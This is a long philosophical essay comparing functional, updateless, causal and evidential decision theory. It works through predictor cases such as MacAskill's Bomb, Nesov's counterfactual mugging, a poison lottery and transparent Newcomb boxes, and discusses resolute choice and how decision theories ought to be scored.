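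Another commenter replied that, before she opened her eyes and saw the bomb, even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to take Left. The first commenter agreed but said that if she has not bound herself, Right is the rational choice given what she cares about, and the second accepted this. Their agreement doesn't help a defender of Left, because MacAskill's agent has not bound herself either.

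This whole discussion assumes that the predictor simulates a conscious copy of the agent. If the simulation is not conscious, an agent who is conscious can conclude that she is real. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* suggested that the predictor could also do without a simulation and deduce what the agent would do by carefully analysing her brain. FDT would still recommend Left, because the prediction would still depend on the agent's decision procedure, but the agent would no longer have any particular reason to think that she is simulated.

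One could respond that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious. This is speculative, but somewhat plausible for a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times. With D at $10 million, however, FDT recommends Left even if the predictor errs once in a million times. It is much less obvious that predicting a single choice that accurately would require a conscious model.

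Some defenders of FDT say that the agent might be merely hypothetical, even if the predictor simulates nobody. Schwarz discusses a comment by dxu, a LessWrong user, who says that a person who refuses to pay a blackmailer is very likely a counterfactual version of herself in an extremely improbable world. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He seems to be right. A simulated agent may exist and wonder what she is, but a merely hypothetical agent doesn't exist, so anyone who wonders whether she is merely hypothetical can rule it out.

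### Which agents the failure rate covers

A predictor's failure rate depends on whose choices she predicts as well as on her skill. If only one agent in a trillion trillion would take Left on seeing a bomb, a predictor who runs no simulation and writes "Right" every time has exactly the failure rate that MacAskill describes. She also plants a bomb for everybody and kills every agent who would take Left. Policy-level reasoning recommends Right when she is the predictor, because taking Left would not keep the bomb out of the box.

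The expected losses in the tables use the probability that the predictor errs about an agent with a given policy, but MacAskill doesn't say that his figure is this probability. It could be an average over all agents. If a fraction *r* of them would take Left on seeing a bomb, the error rate for those agents could be as high as the average divided by *r*. With D at $10 million, policy-level reasoning favours Left only if that rate is below one in 100,000.

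MacAskill's figure is so small that it guarantees this as long as more than one agent in 10¹⁹ would take Left. But the ambiguity matters a great deal for less accurate predictors. Suppose a predictor errs once in a million times overall, and one agent in a thousand would take Left. She could be wrong about one in a thousand of the agents who would take Left without exceeding her overall error rate. Taking Left would then lose $10,000 on average, against about $100 for avoiding the bomb. Even Bomb* leaves some doubt, because it gives an error rate for the situation but doesn't say that the rate holds for agents who would take Left.

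A dishonest predictor would be just as dangerous. She might plant a bomb for everyone and invent the story about forecasts. Let *k* be the prior probability that the predictor does this. If honest predictors practically never err, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of *k* × D, and the policy of avoiding bombs costs about $100. With D at $10 million, policy-level reasoning recommends Right if *k* is above one in 100,000. Hardly anyone would trust the note enough to put *k* below that. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* likewise thinks that an agent who is even slightly unsure how the situation works should nearly always take Right.

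Suppose *k* is smaller, say one in a billion. The policy of taking Left then loses about a cent on average, so policy-level reasoning recommends it. Now an agent with this policy sees a bomb. An honest predictor would have planted it with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, and a dishonest one would have planted it for certain, so the odds are about 10¹⁵ to one that the predictor is dishonest. UDT still recommends taking Left. This is harder to accept than the original recommendation, because the agent is now practically certain that the bomb would have been there whatever her policy was.

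MacAskill can avoid these complications by stipulating that the agent is certain the story is true and that the error rate holds for agents like her. These additions hardly make the case more far-fetched than it already is.

### If the predictor never errs

As Demski noted, if the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take Left never finds a bomb there. Supposing that she sees one and takes Left is then contradictory, so FDT never leads anyone to burn.

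Soares defends this kind of reasoning in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The correspondent suspected that many problems involving perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares replied that if the world is deterministic, every decision problem contains impossible branches, because the agent considers several acts and a complete description of the world rules out all but one. In his view, the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes impossible, or at least very unlikely.

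One of Soares's examples has no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She is described as knowing that she will take the $100 if and only if the ray hits her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean the ray had hit her, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. The description is then true of her. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 when no ray has hit them, so the description is false of them. Soares counts this in their favour, because nobody can put them into that bad situation by telling them they are in it.

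His other example does involve a predictor. An agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the house has termites sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. An agent who pays therefore gets the letter only when the house has no termites, and an agent who refuses gets it only when the house has them. EDT recommends paying because, given the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites. Soares recommends refusing because her policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. An agent who pays loses as much to termites as one who refuses, and also loses $1,000 whenever the house has none.

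The same reasoning applies to Bomb with a perfect predictor. Either Left contains a bomb and the agent takes Right, or Left is empty and she takes it. An agent who would take Left even when she sees a bomb makes it impossible for the predictor to plant one. Soares would describe the sight of the bomb as part of a scenario that the predictor considers and finds contradictory.

This answers a version of Bomb that MacAskill didn't propose, since his predictor sometimes errs. A commenter on Schwarz's blog made a similar reply to his examples, which involve blackmail and transparent boxes, arguing that nearly all the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors in all of them to be fallible, so the situations are possible.

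Soares says that the termite problem works just as well if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposes the more general slogan that decisions are for making bad outcomes unlikely. That slogan suits someone reasoning about policies, since a perfect predictor and one who errs once in a trillion trillion times are almost the same at that level. But the difference matters a great deal to an agent looking at a real bomb, because if the predictor can err, she can take Left without contradiction, and she will burn if she does. Soares's argument from impossibility gives her no reason to take Left, so a defender of Left has to argue that she should still weigh the outcome by how unlikely it was.

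### A version without the gaps

MacAskill's objection still applies if the predictor examines the agent's brain, without creating a conscious copy of her, and forecasts how she would respond to a bomb in Left. Suppose the predictor is wrong about one in a million of the agents who would take Left and one in a million of those who would take Right, and the agent is certain that all this is true. If D is $10 million, FDT still recommends Left. An agent with that policy who sees a bomb knows that she is real, that the predictor has made a mistake about her, and that she can still pay $100 and live.

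## A coin bet already lost: the case for judging policies in advance

In Bomb, the agent burns only if the predictor makes a mistake. The comparison with a lost gamble failed because a gambler normally can't back out once he knows the result. A better argument for judging policies in advance would use a bet in which the predictor makes no mistake and the loser can still back out.

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes such a bet. An agent meets a predictor she knows to be honest. It tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on her choice, she will never meet the predictor again, and she first hears of the bet after the coin has landed.

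Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

After the toss, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot cause her to receive anything. An EDT agent also refuses, because she knows the coin landed tails and paying is no evidence that it landed heads. UDT recommends paying. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts, and adds that CDT seems to recommend paying if the predictor will keep coming back, since paying now would improve the agent's chances of winning later.

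Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. The agent didn't know about the bet in advance, so she had no opportunity to sign a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused. With such a contract, anybody would pay the $100. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so she can't be paying for the sake of a richer counterpart in another branch.

She might still wonder whether she is a simulation. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, Nesov's bet is equivalent to Identical Rooms, because on heads the predictor would simulate her and tell the simulation that the coin had landed tails. If so, she has a 50% chance of being the simulation, and paying is worth $4,950 even after she accounts for everything she has seen, provided she cares about what the real person receives. A CDT agent who cared about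 that would pay too. The bet tests policy-level reasoning only if the predictor forecasts her choice without simulating her, for example by examining her brain, so that she can be sure the coin really landed tails.

### Paying your debts to a predictor

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Vaniver argued against Guaranteed Payoffs with a smaller bet. A good predictor offers an agent a two-to-one bet on a fair coin. If she calls the toss correctly, she may demand $2, but the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. If she calls it wrongly, she may pay $1 or back out. Being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet. Once she has lost, though, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar, so someone known to follow the principle can never profit from such a bet.

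Most people think they should pay their gambling debts, which makes Vaniver's bet sound more reasonable than Nesov's. But people who pay their debts usually have a promise to keep or a reputation to protect. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a lottery company coming to your house while you are out, selling its last two tickets for $100 each. One of them will win $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you, it loses, and the commenter asked whether you should pay him back. Another commenter said yes, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to maintain and want Bob to do the same again. Neither of those reasons applies to a predictor you will never meet again.

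Making the bet symmetrical doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay either way always gains $9,900, and one who would refuse either way gets nothing, so refusing looks foolish. An EDT agent who has seen the coin will probably pay too, because paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. The symmetrical bet is therefore a problem for CDT, much as Newcomb's problem is, but it doesn't show that an agent should ignore what she has learned.

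### A fatal version

This version of Nesov's bet stakes the agent's life instead of money. A machine draws one ball from 99 black balls and one white ball. If the ball is white, a predictor tells the agent the result and offers her a cup of deadly poison, which she may refuse. If the ball is black, she falls unconscious and somebody gives her the same poison. The predictor has the only antidote, and gives it to her if and only if it forecasts that she would drink the cup after a white draw.

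If the predictor is perfect, the policies have these results:

| Policy after a white draw | Black ball (99 in 100) | White ball (1 in 100) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | Poisoned and cured | Dies | 99% |
| Refuse | Poisoned and dies | Lives | 1% |

Policy-level reasoning recommends drinking. Soares's argument from impossibility doesn't apply, because even with a perfect predictor, one agent in a hundred faces the cup. She can draw white, drink and die without the predictor having been wrong about her.

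The trade-off is also easier to defend than the one in Bomb, which saves $100, because only the agent's own survival is at stake. Someone who refuses to put a price on her life can reject Left in Bomb, but an agent who wants above all to stay alive has the strongest reason to prefer the policy of drinking here. If the predictor errs with probability *e* about both drinkers and refusers, drinking gives a 0.99 × (1 − *e*) chance of survival and refusing gives 0.01 + 0.99 × *e*. Drinking is the better policy whenever *e* is below about 49.5%, so the predictor can be far less accurate than Bomb requires.

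After a white draw, however, the agent has not been poisoned, so she needs no antidote and will live if she puts down the cup. Under both CDT and EDT, she should put it down. Her death wouldn't save anybody else. Even if a hundred people had each drawn from their own machine, the antidotes the others received would have depended on forecasts about them, not about her.

She also has to consider whether the story is true. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined the predictor asking for fifteen murders, in return for something of enormous value that it would have given if the coin had landed the other way. Another replied that someone who receives such a request has more likely gone insane than met a predictor. A third suggested imagining a world where such predictors are familiar and have long kept their word.

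As in Bomb, an agent who reasons about policies has to include such doubts in the prior, but here drinking remains the better policy even when the doubts are much larger. Suppose that, before any offer, she was half as likely to meet an impostor as a real predictor, and that impostors offer everyone the cup and cure nobody. A real predictor offers the cup after only one draw in a hundred, so when someone offers it to her, the odds are 50 to 1 that he is an impostor. Drinking is still the better policy because it saves her in 99% of her encounters with real predictors. Refusing saves her in 1% of those and in all her encounters with impostors, which are only half as common. UDT therefore recommends drinking even though she is 98% sure that the person offering the cup is an impostor.

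### What a predictor does to a game tree

Game theorists represent a single agent's decision problem as a tree. Chance determines the branch at some forks, the agent chooses at others, and each path ends in an outcome with a utility. A set of the agent's forks that she can't tell apart is called an information set, and a policy specifies one act for each information set.

Take one information set and hold the rest of the policy fixed. Let *r*(*a*) be the prior probability that she reaches this set if her policy there is to do act *a*. Let *h*(*a*) be her average utility if she reaches it, and *w*(*a*) her average utility if she doesn't. The value of the policy is

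V(*a*) = *r*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) + (1 − *r*(*a*)) × *w*(*a*)

Policy-level reasoning picks the act with the highest V(*a*), while act-level reasoning picks the act with the highest *h*(*a*) once the agent knows she has reached the set.

In an ordinary tree, what she would do at an information set matters only if she gets there. So *r* and *w* are the same for every act, and the act with the highest *h* also has the highest V, as long as she has some chance of reaching the set. This is why a person who plans on Sunday to take an umbrella on Monday if it rains does the same thing as a person who waits until Monday and looks out of the window.

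A predictor breaks the agreement by responding to what she would do at an information set before she reaches it, or on paths where she never reaches it at all. With *e* for the predictor's error rate and D for the loss from burning, the cases compare as follows:

| Case and policy | Chance of facing the choice | Result if she faces it | Result if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's bet: pay | 1/2 | −$100 | $10,000 |
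| Nesov's bet: refuse | 1/2 | $0 | $0 |
| Poison: drink | 1/100 | Dies | Lives |
| Poison: refuse | 1/100 | Lives | Dies |
| Bomb: Left | *e* | −D | $0 |
| Bomb: Right | 1 − *e* | −$100 | $0 |

In Nesov's bet and the poison case, her policy changes what happens when she doesn't face the choice. In Bomb, it changes how likely she is to face it. (The figures for Bomb assume that she takes Left whenever it is empty.)

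Demski similarly says that in a one-player game, FDT recommends the strategy that is optimal from the start, while CDT requires the strategy to be optimal again from each later point, which game theorists call subgame optimality. One can also draw the tree with the forecast as an extra fork in the same information set, as if the agent chose once for the predictor and once for real. This doesn't change the values of the policies, but it implies that the agent can't tell whether she is making the real choice, which is misleading if the predictor only examined her brain.

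Both sides can accept the algebra. A defender of policies will say updating on what one sees is a shortcut to the best policy, and that the shortcut fails when predictors are involved. A critic will say planning in advance is only a way of working out what will be best when the time comes, so the agent should abandon a plan that is no longer best. The formula shows where they disagree, but it doesn't settle which quantity a rational agent should maximise.

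### The sandwich objection

MacAskill has a simpler reason for rejecting the prior. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by your prior, but you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that the prior is for evaluating policies, and a policy can depend on what you learn. Suppose, for illustration, that you were 80% confident you would prefer avocado to hummus, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 to you and the other 6. Under the prior, always eating avocado has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, always eating hummus 6.8, and eating whichever you turn out to prefer 10. Under the best policy, you therefore eat hummus if you find that you prefer it. Evaluating policies and evaluating acts give the same answer here because nobody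 has predicted your choice and acted on the prediction.

This answers the objection. MacAskill's misunderstanding was natural, though, because he was replying to a criterion that Demski had given him in a comment, and the original FDT paper doesn't state it. Vaniver admits to being confused for some time by the word "updateless", which sounded like advice to ignore one's surroundings. Vaniver also thinks that the step from considering only an act's effects to considering everything connected with it still needs a better justification than anyone has given.

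The choice of prior matters when there might be more than one kind of predictor. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay in Nesov's bet. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise Nesov's predictor. Being willing to pay is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and being unwilling is worth *p* × $10,000, so she should be willing only if *p* is below about 33%. If her prior gave No-mega a 50% chance, under UDT she should refuse even when she is certain that she has met Nesov's predictor. One commenter asked why anyone would go on using an old prior instead of their present beliefs. The defender again answers that the value of a policy includes what it earns in situations other than the present one.

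### Would a rational agent choose to become a policy follower?

Suppose someone offers the agent a pill before the machine draws a ball and the predictor makes its forecast. The pill will make her drink the poison if the ball is white. A CDT agent takes it, because it will cause the predictor to forecast that she would drink, which raises her chance of survival from 1% to 99%. An EDT agent takes it too. So both theories recommend taking a pill that, after a white draw, will make her do something irrational by their own standards.

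Demski thinks this counts against them. In many of these problems, CDT and EDT agents would choose to follow FDT if they could choose how to make their later decisions, whereas an FDT agent would choose to keep following FDT. A theory of rational choice ought to cover the choice of a decision theory, and it is awkward if it then recommends a different one. Another commenter on MacAskill's post used this idea to define the right act as whatever would be done by the agent that CDT recommends building. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and switches to hummus at lunch.

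The argument moves CDT only part of the way to UDT. Once the predictor has examined a CDT agent's brain, the pill can only kill her, so she refuses it. An EDT agent who doesn't know the colour of the ball would still take it, because taking it is evidence that the predictor made the favourable forecast. Once she learns that the ball is white, she refuses it too. Both agents would agree to follow the policy that looks best when they agree to it, but neither would agree to go back to a prior that excludes what she now knows, which UDT requires of someone who has already seen the bomb or lost the toss.

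A correct theory also probably doesn't have to recommend itself in every situation. MacAskill points out that in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow any other theory. FDT would presumably recommend the same, since followers who could convert in time would do better by converting. FDT's defenders call such a world unfair because it punishes people for the theory they follow, not for what they choose. They can restrict the argument to fair problems if they can define fairness without relying on FDT. Without that restriction, every theory fails to recommend itself in some problem.

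MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, a view he calls global causal decision theory. On this view, the right disposition is the one it would be best to have, and the right act is the one it would be best to do. In the poison case, this implies that the agent should want to be someone who would drink, even though drinking is irrational. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, similarly argues that a rational policy can include irrational decisions, and that the rival theories are compatible because they answer different questions.

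Demski replies that separating the levels clarifies the self-endorsement argument but doesn't answer it, because he holds that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best acts. One of Nesov's commenters said more bluntly that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays had "better bloody well" pay when the time comes. This is partly just a fact about dispositions, since an agent who refuses the cup was not disposed to drink it and so can't have had the benefits of that disposition. But she might conclude that she is lucky not to be such a person, unless her reason for becoming one before the draw still counts.

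### Whether an earlier plan has authority

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave earlier plans this kind of authority in his theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Suppose an agent foresees that she will be tempted to depart from her best plan. A sophisticated chooser, in McClennen's terms, takes the temptation as given and makes the best plan she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, without needing a contract or a pill. If she had known about Nesov's bet beforehand and resolved to pay, she would pay.

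Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that a person who carries out an earlier decision is still in rational control, and that the decision seems to have authority over her. But Nesov's agent learned of the bet and of her loss at the same moment, so she has no earlier decision to stick to, as resolute choice requires. Policy-level reasoning has to give authority to a plan that she never made but would have made if asked. The general commitment proposed in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* would supply such a decision, but only for people who have actually made that commitment.

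Bermúdez (2010) raises a difficulty that applies even to plans people do make. He argues that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. In the poison case, drinking looks wise before the draw, but the person has to drink after it. She can still imagine her earlier perspective, but she favoured the plan then because she didn't know which ball the machine would draw, and people normally have no reason to defer to an earlier self who knew less.

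In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reject the authority of plans. In one of their puzzles, God offers Donald Trump, who is in Purgatory, two extra days in Heaven for each further day that he first spends in Hell. He accepts every time, and so never leaves Hell. Arntzenius and his coauthors deny that this pattern is irrational if each decision is rational. They argue that a rule about patterns could not motivate anyone, because people make individual decisions at particular times, and that someone whose every choice is rational is beyond criticism. In their view, such people instead lack the ability to bind themselves.

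Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines this defence through another of their cases, Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to her, the second is worth 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which costs her 10. Whatever she does about the others, taking one more piece makes her better off, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the first ten would have left her with about 0.999. (Eve's trouble comes from having infinitely many choices and not from a predictor. There isn't even a best policy, since whatever finite number of pieces she takes, one more would be better.)

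Eve would bind herself to stop after a certain number of pieces if she could. Meacham attributes to Arntzenius and his colleagues the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He notes that binding can mean either having an extra option, which takes the agent straight to the outcome that a plan would have led to, or having the willpower to carry out a plan. Only an extra option helps a follower of standard decision theory. If her plan requires an act that the theory forbids, she can't carry it out and still follow the theory, however strong her will is.

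The Binding Principle would also protect CDT and EDT in the poison case. Their followers die in 99 draws out of 100, but only because nobody offered them the pill. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. He compares it to an older excuse, that bad results arise only for agents who can't leave their choice to chance, and finds both weak for similar reasons. This seems right, because people need advice about the options they have, and an agent without a pill still has to decide whether to drink. Rejecting the principle allows the 99 deaths to count against the two theories, but it doesn't show that the deaths outweigh the oddity of telling a healthy person to drink poison.

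Meacham also describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the comprehensive strategy that is best according to her initial beliefs. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, where a problem consists of her beliefs, her utilities and the acts open to her. This is close to UDT, but it doesn't use algorithms or impossible suppositions about their output, and it can be combined with either causal or evidential expected utility. Someone can therefore accept policy-level reasoning without accepting FDT's account of what depends on a decision procedure, and MacAskill's doubts about whether two calculators run the same algorithm would not apply to their view.

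Defenders of the policy would still have to explain why the agent with the white ball should drink. She was never poisoned, so she doesn't owe her life to the predictor's favourable forecast, as she would have if the ball had been black. The policy would have saved her in the other 99 possible draws, but it hasn't benefited her in the actual one.

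## Transparent boxes: which theory does better, and by what measure

An agent who draws the white ball gains nothing from her willingness to drink. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent with the best policy usually does gain from it, and the theories disagree about what she should do once she has. The small box holds $1,000, and the big box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. She can see into both, and may take both or only the big one. The predictor, whose error rate is 1%, forecasts what she would do if she saw the million, and puts it in the big box only if the forecast is that she would leave the $1,000. The two main policies have these expected values:

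- Leave the $1,000 if the million is there, otherwise take it: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes whatever they hold: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who sees the million can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, and Guaranteed Payoffs requires it. FDT and UDT recommend leaving $1,000 that she could take. So the best policy conflicts with the best act, as in Bomb, but here an agent who follows the policy loses $1,000 rather than her life.

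Schwarz thinks FDT's recommendation is insane even here. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that leaving the $1,000 "may look strange, but it works", because followers of FDT almost always find the big box full and followers of CDT and EDT almost always find it empty. Adelstein, who rejects FDT, grants that many people find leaving the $1,000 intuitive. He says many beginners adopt something like FDT, while nearly all specialists reject it, but he cites no survey of either group, so this is only his impression.

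### From $1,000 to a life

Leaving $1,000 behind is a small sacrifice for someone who is getting $1 million, but policy-level reasoning also recommends leaving much larger sums. If the small box held $900,000, the policy of leaving it would have an expected value of $999,000, against $910,000 for taking both boxes. By this reasoning, the agent should take both only if the small box holds more than about $989,900.

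She could also lose her life in this way. Suppose she and her two children are dying of the same disease. The small box holds a dose of medicine for her. The big box holds doses for the children, but only if the predictor forecast that she would leave her own dose on seeing theirs. If she cares more about her children's lives than her own, her best policy is to leave her dose, because the children then live 99 times in 100 instead of once in 100. Yet when she sees all three doses, she can save everyone by taking both boxes. UDT recommends that she leave her dose and die, even though nobody else needs it. Agents with this policy face the fatal choice 99% of the time, so a defender can't reply that it almost never arises.

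In Bomb, by contrast, the agent sees the result of an unfavourable forecast. The same happens with the boxes if the predictor instead forecasts what she would do on seeing the big box empty, and fills it if she would then leave the $1,000. The policy of leaving the $1,000 only when the big box is empty is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, while always taking both is still worth $11,000. When the predictor errs about an agent with the better policy, she sees that the big box is empty, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

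In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Elias Schmied regards Bomb as a version of the transparent boxes problem designed to be as counterintuitive as possible. An agent who sees the million only has to act in the way that makes seeing it likely, whereas the agent in Bomb has to act as if her situation were practically impossible.

In the version with the empty box, the policy of leaving the small box is better beforehand by $980,000 − 0.01 × *S*, where *S* is the value of what the small box holds:

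| Value of what the small box holds | Advantage of the policy of leaving it |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,990 |
| $100,000 | $979,000 |
| $10 million | $880,000 |
| $98 million | $0 |

The case can be changed so that the agent has swallowed poison, the small box holds the only antidote, and she values her life at $10 million. When she finds the big box empty, UDT recommends that she leave the antidote and die, even though doing so won't get her the $1,000,000. UDT recommends this even if the predictor is far less accurate than the one in Bomb, because the prize is $1,000,000 instead of $100.

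A person who would leave the $1,000 but take the antidote has to explain the difference. Perhaps she values her life at more than $98 million. She can check this by asking whether, before the forecast, she would accept a 1% chance of death to raise her chance of winning the million from 1% to 99%. If she wouldn't, UDT also recommends taking the antidote.

If she would accept that risk, she needs another reason to stop. She might give equal weight to the views from before the forecast and from in front of the boxes, and leave the small box only if the policy's advantage beforehand exceeds what she would now lose. She would then leave the small box if it held up to about $970,300, but take it if it held the antidote. But if the prize were $20 million, following the same rule would mean leaving the antidote and dying. It is also hard to see why the two views should have equal weight.

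Or she might leave the small box only when the forecast has benefited her. This is a difference in kind, and it gives the answer many people want in Bomb, where the agent who burns has gained nothing. It doesn't save the mother, because her children have already benefited. It is also hard to justify for someone who reasons about policies, because a policy's expected value depends on the size and probability of each outcome, regardless of who has already benefited. The two simplest places to draw the line are at the extremes: she can take even the $1,000, as MacAskill recommends, or leave anything worth less than $98 million.

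One of MacAskill's commenters attributed the reaction to Bomb to horror. Horror could explain why people reject the policy of taking Left, but it poorly explains why they reject the act, because an agent who sees the bomb and takes Left faces certain death rather than a tiny chance of it. It also can't explain why anyone objects to leaving $1,000 in a box, which isn't horrifying.

### Four ways of keeping score

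Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important test of a decision theory is how much utility its followers get, and claim that FDT does best. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of the test but finds several different measures in their paper. Sometimes they ask how an agent does over her life, sometimes how she does on average if she faces a problem repeatedly, and sometimes how she does in expectation, without saying when to calculate it. They also count what she would get in worlds other than her own. In the original version of the transparent boxes, where the predictor forecasts her response to the million, the choice of measure matters a great deal:

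| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The problem now faced, with the million in view | Taking both is better by $1,000 |
| Expected value by the prior | Leaving the $1,000 is better by $979,010 |
| Average over many rounds, with a new forecast each time | Leaving the $1,000 is better by about $979,010 a round |
| Total over a lifetime | Depends on which problems the agent meets |

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he denies that this is the right test. In a 2019 reply to a commenter, he proposed comparing the theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove that it is the better test.

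His test gives the followers of each theory the same boxes. Suppose each group faces 50 full big boxes and 50 empty ones. The CDT agents take both boxes every time and collect $50,100,000. The FDT agents leave the $1,000 whenever they see the million, and collect $50,050,000. But a defender of FDT will point out that the test assigns boxes without regard to what the agents would do, so the sample no longer reflects a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Letting the predictor fill the boxes restores the correlation, and then the FDT agents win easily because they mostly get better boxes. Schwarz doesn't think this shows that they choose better.

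The lifetime measure doesn't clearly favour any of the theories. MacAskill considers which theory he would want his child to follow, a question Yudkowsky and Soares raise in support of FDT. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, since she would then take everything there was. Schwarz similarly imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that maximises its lifetime utility. The engineer would avoid FDT if somebody planned to offer its followers only bad options. MacAskill adds that no human brain could constantly do the calculations any of these theories requires, so the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules.

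Adelstein argues that EDT sometimes beats FDT if the winner is whoever ends up best off on average. In the smoking case, EDT agents abstain, and people who abstain are healthier. But EDT agents are healthier on average only if the lesion is less common among them. If it is equally common among followers of both theories, they get cancer equally often, and the FDT agents also get the pleasure of smoking. Adelstein is right that an average can mislead, but his example shows that the result depends on whether we compare people who act differently or people who follow different theories.

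### An evolutionary contest

Topper (2020) had FDT compete directly against other decision theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. Topper also showed that FDT does well on more classical game theory problems, and argued that its potential superiority is robust and extends to human problems.

If agents left descendants in proportion to their winnings, selection would strongly favour FDT in the transparent boxes. If one agent in a thousand followed FDT at the start and the rest took both boxes, FDT's followers would make up about 8% of the population after one generation, 89% after two and 99.9% after three. They would also spread in Bomb if each generation faced MacAskill's predictor and the survivors reproduced according to the money they kept, because the predictor would kill almost none of them.

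Topper's contest makes the theory more concrete, and the calculation shows that agents with a higher expected value by the prior can come to outnumber the others. But selection favours whatever has the best average result in a given environment, whether or not the act was rational, so a simulation with different payoffs could favour a different theory. Such a simulation can't settle whether an agent in front of a full box should leave the $1,000.

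Schwarz also points out that evolution could produce cooperative behaviour without changing anyone's decision theory. For example, two identical prisoners each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each gets five years, and if neither does, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she cares about the other prisoner's sentence as much as her own, she has no reason to confess. If the other stays silent, confessing raises their combined sentence from two years to ten, and if the other confesses, it is ten years either way. Schwarz would therefore build a CDT agent who cares about others. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

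*Found Paper*, by the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023), linked to the simulation, and readers argued about how to score the theories. In their example, one transparent box holds either $1 or $100, and the agent may take the money or leave it. The predictor puts in $100 with 99% probability if it forecasts that she would leave $1, and with 1% probability if it forecasts that she would take $1.

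One commenter argued that a fair comparison puts both agents in exactly the same situation with the same options. If they both see $1, the EDT agent takes it and the FDT agent gets nothing. If they both see $100, they both take it. If neither has looked yet and both can bind themselves, the EDT agent binds herself to leave the $1, and they do equally well.

Another commenter replied with the case of an agent who learns the rules only after she has seen the money, too late to bind herself. Before she looks, an FDT agent can expect 0.99 × $100 = $99, and an EDT agent 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99. The first commenter answered that an agent who doesn't know the rules could be about to meet any predictor, including one who punishes followers of FDT. On this view, anyone who scores her before she looks should average over everything she thinks might happen, not only over the problem in the example.

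That seems right, and it limits what a single example can prove. The figures of $99 and $1.99 show which policy is better if the agent will meet this predictor, but they show that being an FDT agent was better given her beliefs before she looked only if she thought this predictor sufficiently more likely than predictors who reward the opposite behaviour.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to what they call fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem. This excludes a case in which a tyrant tortures everyone who believes in FDT, whatever they choose.

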